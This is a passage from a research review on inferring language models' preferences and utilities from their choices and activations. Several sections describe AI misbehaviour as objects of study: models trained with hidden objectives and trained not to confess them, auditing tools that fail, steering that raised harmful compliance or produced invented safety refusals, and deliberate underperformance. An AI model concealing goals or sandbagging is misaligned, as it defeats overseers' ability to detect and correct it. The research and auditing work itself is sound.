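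These results assume that the analyst has the right account of how the agent chooses. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2023, Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked which mistakes in that account matter. Assuming the wrong level of noise in a softmax policy only rescales the reward, but assuming the wrong discount factor can distort it. Suppose an agent chooses a reward of 10 now over a different reward one step later. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9, she will infer that the later reward is less than about 11.1. If the true factor is 0.6, it could be as high as about 16.7.

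### When we don't know how rational the chooser is

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the chooser is even roughly rational. The paper is about AI systems that learn human preferences, but its argument uses only the chooser's behaviour, so it also applies to language models.

A model that always recommends treating patients may assign higher utility to recovery than to illness and choose the action with the highest utility. It may instead assign higher utility to illness and always choose the action with the lowest utility. Or it may have no preferences and follow a fixed rule of recommending treatment. All three accounts predict the same recommendations.

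Armstrong and Mindermann describe the chooser as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the chooser's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the analyst knows the environment and the policy perfectly, and that the policy always picks the same action in a given situation. A pair is compatible with the observations if applying the planner to the reward function gives the observed policy.

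Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy, so the reward could be anything, including zero. As a result, whatever an assistant does to serve the chooser, some reward function that fits the observations makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

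Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main contribution is to show that this doesn't help here. It measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and the argument goes as follows:

1. Any compatible pair can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
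2. A short program can turn the policy into a planner that always follows it, and pair that planner with a reward of zero.
3. Another short program can turn the policy into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the chooser does and 0 for anything else, and pair it with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
4. These artificial pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
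5. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction. For any sensible pair, there is thus an equally plausible one, by this measure, in which the chooser wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

Compactness gives a sensible explanation of a model's choices little advantage over one that treats them as a fixed rule. "Choose whatever helps patients most" is much shorter than a list of every recommendation a model would make. But if that sentence generates all the recommendations, a program can use it to produce them and then label the result a fixed rule. That program is longer than the sensible explanation by at most the few instructions needed for the relabelling.

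The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. One could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest description, but that would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is usually more complex than the artificial ones, because it must specify which of the chooser's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. The main point holds without the conjecture, because simplicity can't identify the intended pair if the artificial ones are equally simple.

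### Ways of ruling out the wrong explanations

Researchers usually reduce ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning by observing the chooser in more environments. If the chooser always acts optimally, enough varied environments can identify its reward function up to its zero point and scale. But this method requires knowing that the chooser is optimal. A model that always picks the worst option under the opposite reward function makes the same choices as an optimal one, so observing it in more environments can't distinguish the two.

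Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we need normative assumptions about what the chooser is likely to value or what counts as reasonable behaviour. We can't learn these assumptions from the behaviour itself. People make them about one another all the time. If someone walks into a glass door, we suppose that she didn't see it, not that she wanted to hurt herself. The theorem shows that this judgement depends on more than the observed action, but it doesn't make the judgement doubtful.

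A more practical approach is to allow only particular kinds of error. Owain Evans and colleagues, whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, estimated people's preferences together with biases such as planning too few steps ahead. Helzner does something similar for language models, as do Abels and colleagues. Both require the sensitivity parameter to be zero or positive, so a chooser can be insensitive to utility but can't seek out low utility. Without this restriction, a sensitivity of 3 with one set of utilities would fit exactly as well as a sensitivity of −3 with the sign of every utility reversed.

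Assuming a positive sensitivity is sensible for most purposes, but less safe for language models than for people. A model can play a contrary character, or follow an instruction to give bad answers, and may then choose the worst option quite reliably. An analyst who relies on this assumption will mistake those choices for strange values. She can make it more credible by including questions where one answer is clearly better for any reasonable goal in the task. If a model instructed to make money prefers $5 to $10, she has reason to suspect that it is choosing badly on purpose. This check works only if she knows what the model is trying to do in the test questions and the model behaves the same way in the others.

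### Recovering the rewards used in training

Developers often train language models with an explicit reward, so researchers can compare the reward they recover from behaviour with the one used in training, which they can't do with people. Jared Joselowitz and colleagues tried this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), using small language models trained with reinforcement learning to produce less toxic text. The reward models they recovered predicted human preferences with up to about 80% accuracy. New models trained on a recovered reward did about as well as the originals on toxicity tests, or better.

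In *Learning from Failures* (2025), Nyal Patel and colleagues refined the method by focusing more on pairs of texts that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. They report better results than earlier methods, again on reducing toxicity. Focusing on these pairs makes sense for the same reason that *Utility Engineering* asks more questions about outcomes with similar utilities.

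These experiments show that behaviour can retain a recognisable trace of the training reward, but they don't test whether that reward can be fully recovered. Accuracy on pairs of texts, like the held-out accuracy in *Utility Engineering*, measures only whether the scores are in the right order. Successfully training a new model with the recovered reward doesn't show that the reward is unique, since any reward function that favours the same behaviour could produce a similar model. The trained model may also value something other than the training reward. For example, a model rewarded for avoiding toxic text might have learned to avoid a list of offensive words. A recovered reward that matched this habit would then describe the model better than one that matched the developers' classifier. Researchers could check by testing the model on texts where the word list and the classifier disagree,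 such as a polite threat or a dictionary entry for a slur.

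## Testing whether fitted utilities predict other behaviour

One way to test a fitted reward or utility function is to use it to predict behaviour that played no part in the fitting. Testing a recovered reward on texts where the word list and the classifier disagree is an example. Researchers have only recently begun to test utilities fitted to language models' choices this way.

Held-out accuracy can't replace such a test. The held-out pairs are new combinations of the same outcomes, and the model still answers the same question by printing a letter in the same format. A model whose ranking affected only its answers to this one question could still reach 100% held-out accuracy.

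A transfer test uses the ranking to predict behaviour in a different task. The researcher has to fix her prediction in advance, because with seven models, four tasks and four kinds of outcome, about three of the 112 combinations would seem to support the ranking by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The task also has to differ in more than its wording, or she may only be asking the same question twice. She also needs a positive control, another change to the prompt that should affect the behaviour she is measuring. If neither the control nor the ranking has any effect, the measure may be insensitive.

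### Writing for a cause

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman ran a test with all three parts in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. Three domains concerned lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 across the 28 combinations of model and domain and never fell below 0.889.

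The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, incident postmortems (reports on technical failures) and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For example, a model might write an essay arguing for more bike lanes, and winning would save 60 giant pandas. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three other language models judged which text was better, without knowing what either would fund.

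The table shows how often the judges preferred the text from the first condition, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
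| High-ranked outcome against children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

In the effort comparison, both texts would fund treatment at a children's hospital, but only one prompt urged the model to do its very best. The urging significantly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas a high-ranked outcome did not significantly improve it in any of them.

That count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks because more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes were ties, leaving an average of 138 decisions for each combination. With so few decisions and a correction for testing 28 combinations, a win rate must reach about 64% to be significant. The pooled result is more informative. Its interval excludes an advantage of more than 3.6 percentage points over an even split, whereas the effort instruction had an advantage of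 26.8 points.

### What the controls rule out

The effort instruction shows that the models could write better texts and that the judges could recognise them. The models weren't already doing their best for high-ranked outcomes, because their texts for those outcomes were no better than their texts for the children's hospital prompt, which the effort instruction easily improved on. The models did take the sentence about funding into account, since they wrote worse texts when it promised money for a harmful cause, such as bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

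The models may still not have believed the promise, a possibility that a reader raised in the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about the study. The reply cited the effect of harmful causes and added that when the models reasoned before writing, their reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion. The reasoning is relevant evidence, although a model may have doubts it doesn't write down. The effect of harmful causes is weaker evidence of belief, because a model that had learned to avoid anything to do with bioweapons might write a worse essay without believing that any sponsor existed.

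A model might also have preferences but make the same effort for every cause unless told otherwise, as a conscientious translator would for a client she disliked. Training a model to be helpful on any subject could produce this behaviour, and none of the controls rules out this explanation. If it is right, the preferences might still show in tasks that require a decision, such as which charity to recommend.

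Writing quality may therefore be the wrong thing to measure. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other tasks, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The models solved 57.7% of the problems when the incentive was a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% when it was a low-ranked one, and 57.3% with no incentive. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that even the strongest effort prompt did not raise scores on this benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about the ranking.

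Zhou and Ackerman favour the remaining explanation, that preferences measured by forced choice have no motivating force. The results for harmful causes suggest that this is too broad. Those causes weren't in the fitted rankings, but the models would presumably have put them at the bottom, and a low rank would then have predicted worse writing. The same effect may also appear within the rankings. Among the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the text for the higher-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to the post, a significant result at this end of the scale came entirely from political policies, because the models wrote worse text for the policies they ranked lowest. This after-the-fact finding comes from a small part of the data, but it suggests that models may make less effort for outcomes they rank very low without making more effort for those they rank high.

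Apart from this, larger utility gaps didn't reliably lead to higher win rates. The comparison between the top and bottom thirds is more reliable than this check because it needs only a ranking, while the check depends on the sizes of the gaps. A Thurstonian model estimates those sizes from randomness in the answers, and the researchers removed most of that randomness by setting the temperature to zero.

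The pairs also provide little evidence about the biases that make such rankings alarming. In the religion domain, every model's top three outcomes each saved 1,000 people and its bottom three each saved one, so the outcomes in a typical pair differed much more in how many people were saved than in who they were. A test of religious or national bias would compare outcomes that save the same number of people.

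### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences predicted some kinds of behaviour very well in a study from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 potential donation recipients. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs. They also asked it to rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer, and this ranking correlated with the one from the pairwise choices at 0.91 to 0.92.

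In separate queries, the models recommended which of two recipients a user should donate to. Their recommendations and preferences ranked the recipients in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. Nobody told the models to act on their preferences, but the question about pairs included an acknowledgement that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to do so.

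Low correlations would be surprising here, because a model could give the same assessment of each charity's worth when asked what it prefers and when asked what a user should do. The advice is therefore an undemanding test of whether the fitted utilities predict other behaviour, but it matters in practice because it can direct someone's money. An auditor who knew only the fitted ranking could predict which charities would benefit.

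The researchers also tested refusals, which are further removed from the original question. They repeated each request for donation advice up to 100 times, until the model gave a usable answer, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the recipients ranked lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. A general habit of avoiding controversy could explain this pattern, since it might lead a model both to rank a controversial organisation low and to be reluctant to discuss it.

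Slama and colleagues tested task performance with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told each model that correct answers would help the user win prize money for a named recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third was less accurate for recipients it preferred, but this effect was significant in only one of the two sets of questions. The other two showed no significant relationship. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in only two models would count as weak evidence of generalisation.

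Even where the correlation was 0.64, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference too small for a user to notice. The correlation is high because thousands of questions per recipient make even small differences in accuracy fairly consistent.

Slama and colleagues found no effect on GAIA, which tests general assistants, or on Cybench, which consists of hacking challenges. Both involve longer tasks, in which the models could run code and search the web. They compared each model's five most preferred recipients with its five least preferred, and ran every task five times for each recipient. If the success rate were 50% and the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench, which is too large to detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. Slama and colleagues acknowledge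 that these null results are weak evidence.

Both this study and the writing experiment fit the idea that a model's preferences influence its recommendations much more than its performance, but neither shows why. Training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences on performance, or the preferences may be learned associations that influence only opinions. Slama and colleagues consider both explanations. Comparing versions of one model with more and less helpfulness training could help distinguish them, because only the first explanation implies that weaker training would reveal a larger effect on performance.

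### Stated principles and concrete cases

A model's general principles might also predict its decisions in particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 questions about general principles, each with several concrete scenarios. They put ten paraphrases of each general question to the models and measured how often each principle won. They then measured how often the models followed the same principle in the scenarios. The absolute deviation is

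D = |P(principle A in the scenarios) − P(principle A in general)|

If a model endorsed a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but followed it in only 40% of the scenarios, D would be 0.5. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about reciprocity, such as whether to return a favour, it averaged 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for Gemini. Even a perfectly consistent model would show some deviation, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of a probability and an absolute difference can't be negative. But chance is unlikely to explain deviations as large as 0.9 or 1.0, which GPT-4.1 had on two questions.

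Many of these deviations may not be inconsistencies. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the scenarios, a driverless car can save five pedestrians by hitting one person, or by hitting two. Someone who accepts the first sacrifice could reasonably reject the second, so a "yes" to the general question gives no definite prediction about the two-person case, although a utility function that assigned a number to each death would give one.

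In other scenarios, the model faces a different question from the general one. In one set, it first says whether people prioritise looks over money when choosing a partner, and then has to choose between two women as "Peter", who earns $80,000 a year. A belief about people in general doesn't determine what this character would choose. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, the blogger lydianottingham objects to this role-play, and to treating a forced choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as evidence of gender bias. Gu and colleagues show that a model's general statement of principle can be a poor guide to its choices. To show that the model contradicts itself, they would need general questions whose answers commit it to a particular choice in each scenario.

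### Tasks in which the model can bring about the outcome

In the writing experiment, a model could help its preferred outcome only by impressing a panel of judges. Other experiments use a more direct link between a model's actions and the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to send a small sum in Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Separately, they asked each model to rate a donation to each recipient from 0 to 100.

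All three models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. The correlation between average attempts and stated liking was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.8, so the evidence is suggestive for Claude and weaker for the other two. Claude and Gemini were most persistent when they could choose the recipient, more so than when the user named one they tended to choose, so having a choice seems to have increased their effort regardless of who received the money.

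Another of their experiments tests whether preferences influence a choice that should be random. Users asked the model to pick at random between two activities for a day in Los Angeles. For GPT-5.5 at the high reasoning setting, the correlation between how often it picked an activity and how much it said it liked that activity was 0.81. When the model had a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.07, not significantly different from zero.

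Betley and colleagues also tested whether the models were choosing what they thought best for the users. They had each model rate how good every activity would be for the user, then measured the correlation between the model's picks and its own liking, controlling for these ratings. The correlation remained clearly positive for GPT-5.5 (0.48), Claude Opus 4.7 (0.44) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.39). For Claude Opus 4.8 it fell to 0.14, and the ratings of user welfare predicted its picks better than its liking did. A simple correlation between liking and picking would not have shown this difference between the two Claude models.

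The largest effects came from a task in which the model's answer determined a donation. The user asked for an estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. If the estimate was above a certain number, the user and a friend would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Half the prompts reversed this rule, so a model that ignored the bet would send the donation to the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sent it there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

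Kimi K2.5, which was also in the writing experiment, shifted its estimates too. So at least one of those models responds to a promised donation when it's clear which answer will secure the money. This makes it less likely that the null result on writing came from models disbelieving the promise, and more likely that writing quality was the wrong measure. But the estimates don't test a fitted ranking, because the researchers inferred the models' values from the same shifts they are supposed to explain. The bias was also about as strong when the only consequence was the user and the friend having to run 200 metres naked, so concern for good causes can't be the whole explanation.

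The games that Abels and colleagues used come closer to testing fitted utilities. As the last section described, the models earned more for themselves in the last round than their answers to the one-off tasks predicted. The errors for the partner's earnings and the environment varied by game and model. The fitted utilities were therefore most consistently wrong about how much weight the models gave their own money, even though the tasks and the games offered similar trade-offs between the two players' payoffs.

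### A transfer test for one ranking

Suppose an auditor has a fitted ranking of charities for a model that will process a company's donations. She wants to know whether the ranking predicts how the model treats the charities when nobody asks for its preferences. She could design the test as follows:

1. Choose pairs of charities whose order in the ranking survives swapping the options and rewording the question. Match the two charities in each pair for size and cause. Include some pairs that a second model ranks the other way round, and test both models.
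2. Build a simulated payment system. In each run, the model has two equal donations to send and a limit of eleven attempts. The first ten always fail and the eleventh succeeds, so the model's last attempt decides which charity gets the money. The instructions treat both charities alike, and the order in which they appear is random.
3. Write down the prediction before running anything: in more than half of the runs with an unequal split, the higher-ranked charity will get more of the attempts.
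4. Decide on the smallest effect worth finding. If that is 55% instead of 50%, the auditor needs about 780 runs with an unequal split to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Repeated runs with the same pair tend to resemble one another, so 80 pairs with ten runs each are better than eight pairs with a hundred.
5. Add controls. In some runs, the user says that one donation is urgent. In others, a news item reports that one charity has wasted its donations. A third set uses two invented charities, where neither should have an advantage.

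If the urgent donation gets no more attempts than the other, the task is insensitive, so the auditor has learned nothing about the ranking and needs a different task. A model that alternated between the two payments would produce this result. If the message about urgency has an effect but the news item doesn't, the model responds to instructions but perhaps not to facts about recipients, which would make a null result for the ranking less surprising.

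If both controls work, her confidence in the ranking should rise most when each model favours the charity it ranked higher, even in pairs where the two models' rankings disagree. A charity's general reputation couldn't explain that result, because it would push both models towards the same charity. If both models do favour the same charity in those pairs, something other than their rankings is influencing them, such as how familiar the charity's name is.

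If the higher-ranked charity gets more attempts in about 50% of the runs, the 3.5-point margin of error rules out the 55% she was looking for. She should stop using the ranking to predict how hard the model will try to make a payment. She shouldn't conclude that the model will give impartial advice about charities, since the models Slama and colleagues tested gave strongly partial advice even though their accuracy hardly changed.

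If she finds an effect, she should repeat the test with an instruction to attempt both payments the same number of times. If the effect disappears, the preference matters only where the instructions leave the decision open, and the company can prevent the problem by specifying how to handle failed payments. If it persists, the ranking predicts when the model will depart from its instructions, which is a much stronger reason not to let it process payments unsupervised.

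## Judging claims about internal objectives

Suppose the payment test succeeds, and the higher-ranked charity gets more attempts. The auditor can then predict the model's behaviour in two tasks instead of one. An internal objective is a representation that causes the model's choices by ranking their outcomes. To claim that the model has one, the auditor also has to rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour.

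### Four mechanisms with the same answers

Suppose four systems make the same choice between every pair of outcomes from a list of 500. A lookup table stores a separate answer for each pair. A set of heuristics picks whichever option mentions health or saves more lives. An imitator outputs what it predicts a considerate assistant would say. A planner scores each outcome and picks the option that leads to the highest-scoring one. If we fit utilities to their answers, we get the same result for all four, however much data we collect.

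Different changes to the protocol would expose different systems. The lookup table fails on outcomes that aren't in it. Menus of six outcomes would also expose it, because a list of 500 outcomes makes about 21 trillion such menus, and a model with 27 billion weights couldn't store that many answers one by one. Held-out accuracy wouldn't expose the table, because the analyst withholds those pairs only from her own fitting, and the table still contains them.

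To expose heuristics, a researcher needs cases where following the usual cues no longer leads to the preferred outcome. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the food. Habit alone would not have produced this difference, because no rat had ever pressed the lever and received food it disliked. A researcher could similarly tell a language model that a hospital it usually funds has closed, then check whether the model redirects its payments without a reminder.

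The imitator is harder to tell apart from a planner, but one approach is to change the character the model plays. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a prompt describing a cruel man named Damien Kross. Its fitted utilities then had a correlation of −0.15 with those fitted without a character prompt. The utilities clearly depend on the character, but an obedient planner that took the description as an instruction would also change its choices. A preference that persists through every character, such as avoiding shutdown, would be better evidence of a separate objective. Imitation and planning may also overlap, because an imitator that accurately predicts a planner's choices in new situations probably has to rank outcomes.

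No finite set of tests can rule out every rival explanation, because someone can always propose a longer list of heuristics that passes them all. The tests are still useful, because an explanation that needs a new heuristic for each result soon becomes less believable than one based on a single ranking.

### Three accounts of what an objective is

Most economists would not mind which of the four systems they were studying. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economic models make no claims about the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. For them, an as-if utility function only needs to predict further choices. This division of labour is sensible, because someone who only wants to know what a model will pick from certain menus loses nothing by ignoring its internals, and avoids inventing a motive whenever a utility function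 fits its choices. On this account, we have recovered a utility function once it reproduces the choices, and it is as unique as the theorems about zeros, scales and noise allow. If two functions predict the same choices from every menu, it makes no sense to ask which is really the model's.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further in "True Believers" (1981). We often predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. He imagines Martians who can calculate a stockbroker's every physical movement without realising that the broker is ordering shares. They would predict the order but miss that the broker could have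 placed it in countless other ways. On Dennett's account, called interpretationism, not everything has desires. A lectern doesn't, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know.

For an interpretationist, a utility function fitted to one questionnaire captures only a small part of the evidence, because the right interpretation has to cover everything the system does. The gap between models' advice and their effort therefore matters a good deal. Saying that a model thinks a charity is better is enough to predict its advice. Saying that it wants the charity to prosper also predicts better essays on the charity's behalf, which the writing experiment did not find. Even with all the evidence, there may be no unique utility function. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett accepts that two interpretations could differ substantially and predict equally well,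 and that no deeper fact would then make one of them correct. In that case, no further discovery could improve on partial identification.

Representational realists disagree. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor argues that wanting something requires an internal state that represents it and has the right effects on behaviour. An example from Dennett shows why this might matter. A programmer complained to him that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. Dennett accepted this description, although the program contained no explicit rule to that effect. A realist replies that the early queen is a by-product of what the program does represent, such as the value of each position. If the designers change how it values positions, the habit may disappear while the program still plays to win. Knowing which states cause the moves therefore helps an auditor predict what the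 program will do when circumstances change.

For a realist, recovering a utility function means finding an objective that helps cause the model's choices. A function could fit every choice a model ever makes without the model having such an objective. But evidence from the model's internals might settle questions that its choices leave open, such as whether it seeks the outcomes it represents as good or, as is possible under the planner–reward argument, the ones it represents as bad. An internal objective has a causal role by definition, so a claim to have found one has to meet the realist's standard.

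### Reading utilities from activations

Mazeika and colleagues offer evidence of this kind. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some quantity from them:

û = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of fitted weights, b is a constant, and û is the predicted utility. Mazeika and colleagues showed each model one outcome at a time and trained probes to predict the outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the utilities fitted directly to the models' answers. The researchers conclude that the models contain internal representations of utility.

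Presenting the outcomes one at a time is a good feature of this design, because the probes can't rely on the letters "A" and "B" or on a comparison already under way. But activations contain a lot of information about any text, and a probe can use information that doesn't affect the model's choices. Similarly, one could predict many people's votes from their addresses, even though few people base their vote on their address.

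As a control for this problem, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on a text encoder, a system that turns text into numbers and never chooses anything. The probe on the language model's activations predicted the model's utilities more accurately, but the encoder probe also separated harmful tasks from benign ones, and did so better in one comparison. Some of the information a utility probe detects is therefore present in any system that represents the meaning of the text.

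Information can even be decodable before a model has done much with it. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) uses a game in which Gemma 2 9B chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. Some prompts attach pain to choosing 3, and others attach pleasure to choosing 2. Probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly in the first two of the model's 42 layers. This result was almost guaranteed because one kind of prompt contains the word "pain" and the other contains "pleasure". Even a simple word count retained much of the signal.

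### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and observing the model's choices. Steering, which adds to the representation, tests whether changing it is enough to change a choice. Removing the representation tests whether the choice depends on it.

Gilg and colleagues did both. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, such as a maths problem or a story, and fitted utilities for 6,000 tasks. On tasks not used for training, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The predictions also changed when preferences did. The researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a particular subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe's score for the matching task changed more than its scores for 49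 other tasks.

They then used the probe's weights w as a direction in activation space. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added a small multiple of w to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the multiple's sign, Gemma chose the former task about 1% or 99% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths they report after seeing the results, but that choice is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

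The removal test showed that Gemma does not need the direction to make its choices, even though the direction can control them. When Gilg and colleagues deleted it from every token's activations at various layers, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Oddly, deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75% and 96% the same. One possible reason is that a random direction overlaps with a few unusually large activations on which the model depends for many purposes. Gilg and colleagues suggest that many directions contribute to Gemma's choices, so the model can choose without any one of them. They also acknowledge that deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to affect the choices.

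The preference direction is also not the only one that predicts the utilities. When the researchers removed it from the data and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted the utilities of similar tasks almost as well. Only the original direction worked well on new topics. They therefore claim that a preference direction exists, but not that it is unique, so the identification problem also applies to the model's internal representations. The probe doesn't solve the earlier problem of scale either, because it learns from the fitted utilities, and doubling those doubles its predictions.

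It is also unclear what the direction represents. Positive steering along it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. On ordinary requests, strong steering one way made the model invent safety concerns, while strong steering the other way made it reject work as beneath it. The direction therefore looks more like a general representation of good and bad than a ranking of tasks. Gilg and colleagues present evidence that it does more than increase obedience to the prompt, but they can't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how noticeable a task is.

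In another experiment, the researchers copied the activations from the token that marks the end of the user's message into a second prompt with the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice about 84% of the time. Renaming the tasks from letters to numbers lowered the rate only slightly, to 75%, but with unrelated tasks it fell to 31%. The signal was therefore partly about which task to do and partly just about which position to pick. Someone who saw only the 84% figure might have mistaken the whole signal for a preference.

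### Why a readable direction may not steer

A probe can be accurate even when steering has little effect on a model's choices. The probe for Qwen 3.5 122B was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering moved Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen routes each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer.

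*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a more general reason. A probe looks for the direction that best separates two classes, such as true and false statements, while the behaviour may respond mainly to changes along the difference between the classes' average activations. The most accurate probes had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with that difference, where 1 would mean the same direction. The researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe's direction before side effects reached a set limit. Multiplying these numbers gives an effect between about a third and two-thirds as large as that of steering along the difference itself. Steering can therefore have a weak effect because of the direction chosen, even if the model uses the information.

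*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses the difference between Qwen3's average activations on short-term and long-term texts. Other probes classified the texts slightly more accurately, but adding this difference to the model's activations or subtracting it shifted Qwen3's choices on new questions about short-term and long-term options.

A negative result needs the same care. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted how decisively an agent would choose its action (a rank correlation of 0.77), but steering produced the intended action only 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering in a random direction. The paper doesn't conclude that the agent ignores the information. The probe also predicted only how decisive the agent would be, not which action it would take.

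Even successful interventions may reveal how a model follows instructions, not what it prefers without them. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Dictator Game, in which a player divides money with someone else. One prompt makes the model generous and another makes it selfish. Copying the values of 2,048 internal features from one condition into the other shifted the divisions as expected, and 655 of the features produced nearly the whole effect. But the researchers found these features by comparing two instructed attitudes. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts one direction for a value that a model expresses by default and another for the same value when a prompt requests it. To support a claim about the model's own objective, an intervention should use the default direction and change choices that no instruction has settled.

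### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers can test auditing methods by training a model to behave in a particular way and asking auditors who haven't been told about the behavior to identify it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and four teams investigated it. Three teams found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This suggests that access helps, but four teams is a small sample, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

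In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. Some models learned from examples of the behaviour, and others from documents describing it. All received further training not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated the models. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

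Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the first model continued as raw text outside the chat format.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and their effect depended on the training. With the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but made little difference on models that had learned from examples. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by almost four percentage points. Extra information can mislead an investigator. When one tool steered models towards honesty, they often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its overall success fell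 to 22.3%.

Some gains were much larger than average. For a group of models trained to criticise AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs by conversation, eight with a tool that lists the features active inside the model, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But two tools that only varied the prompts reached 15, so access to internals helped here without being necessary.

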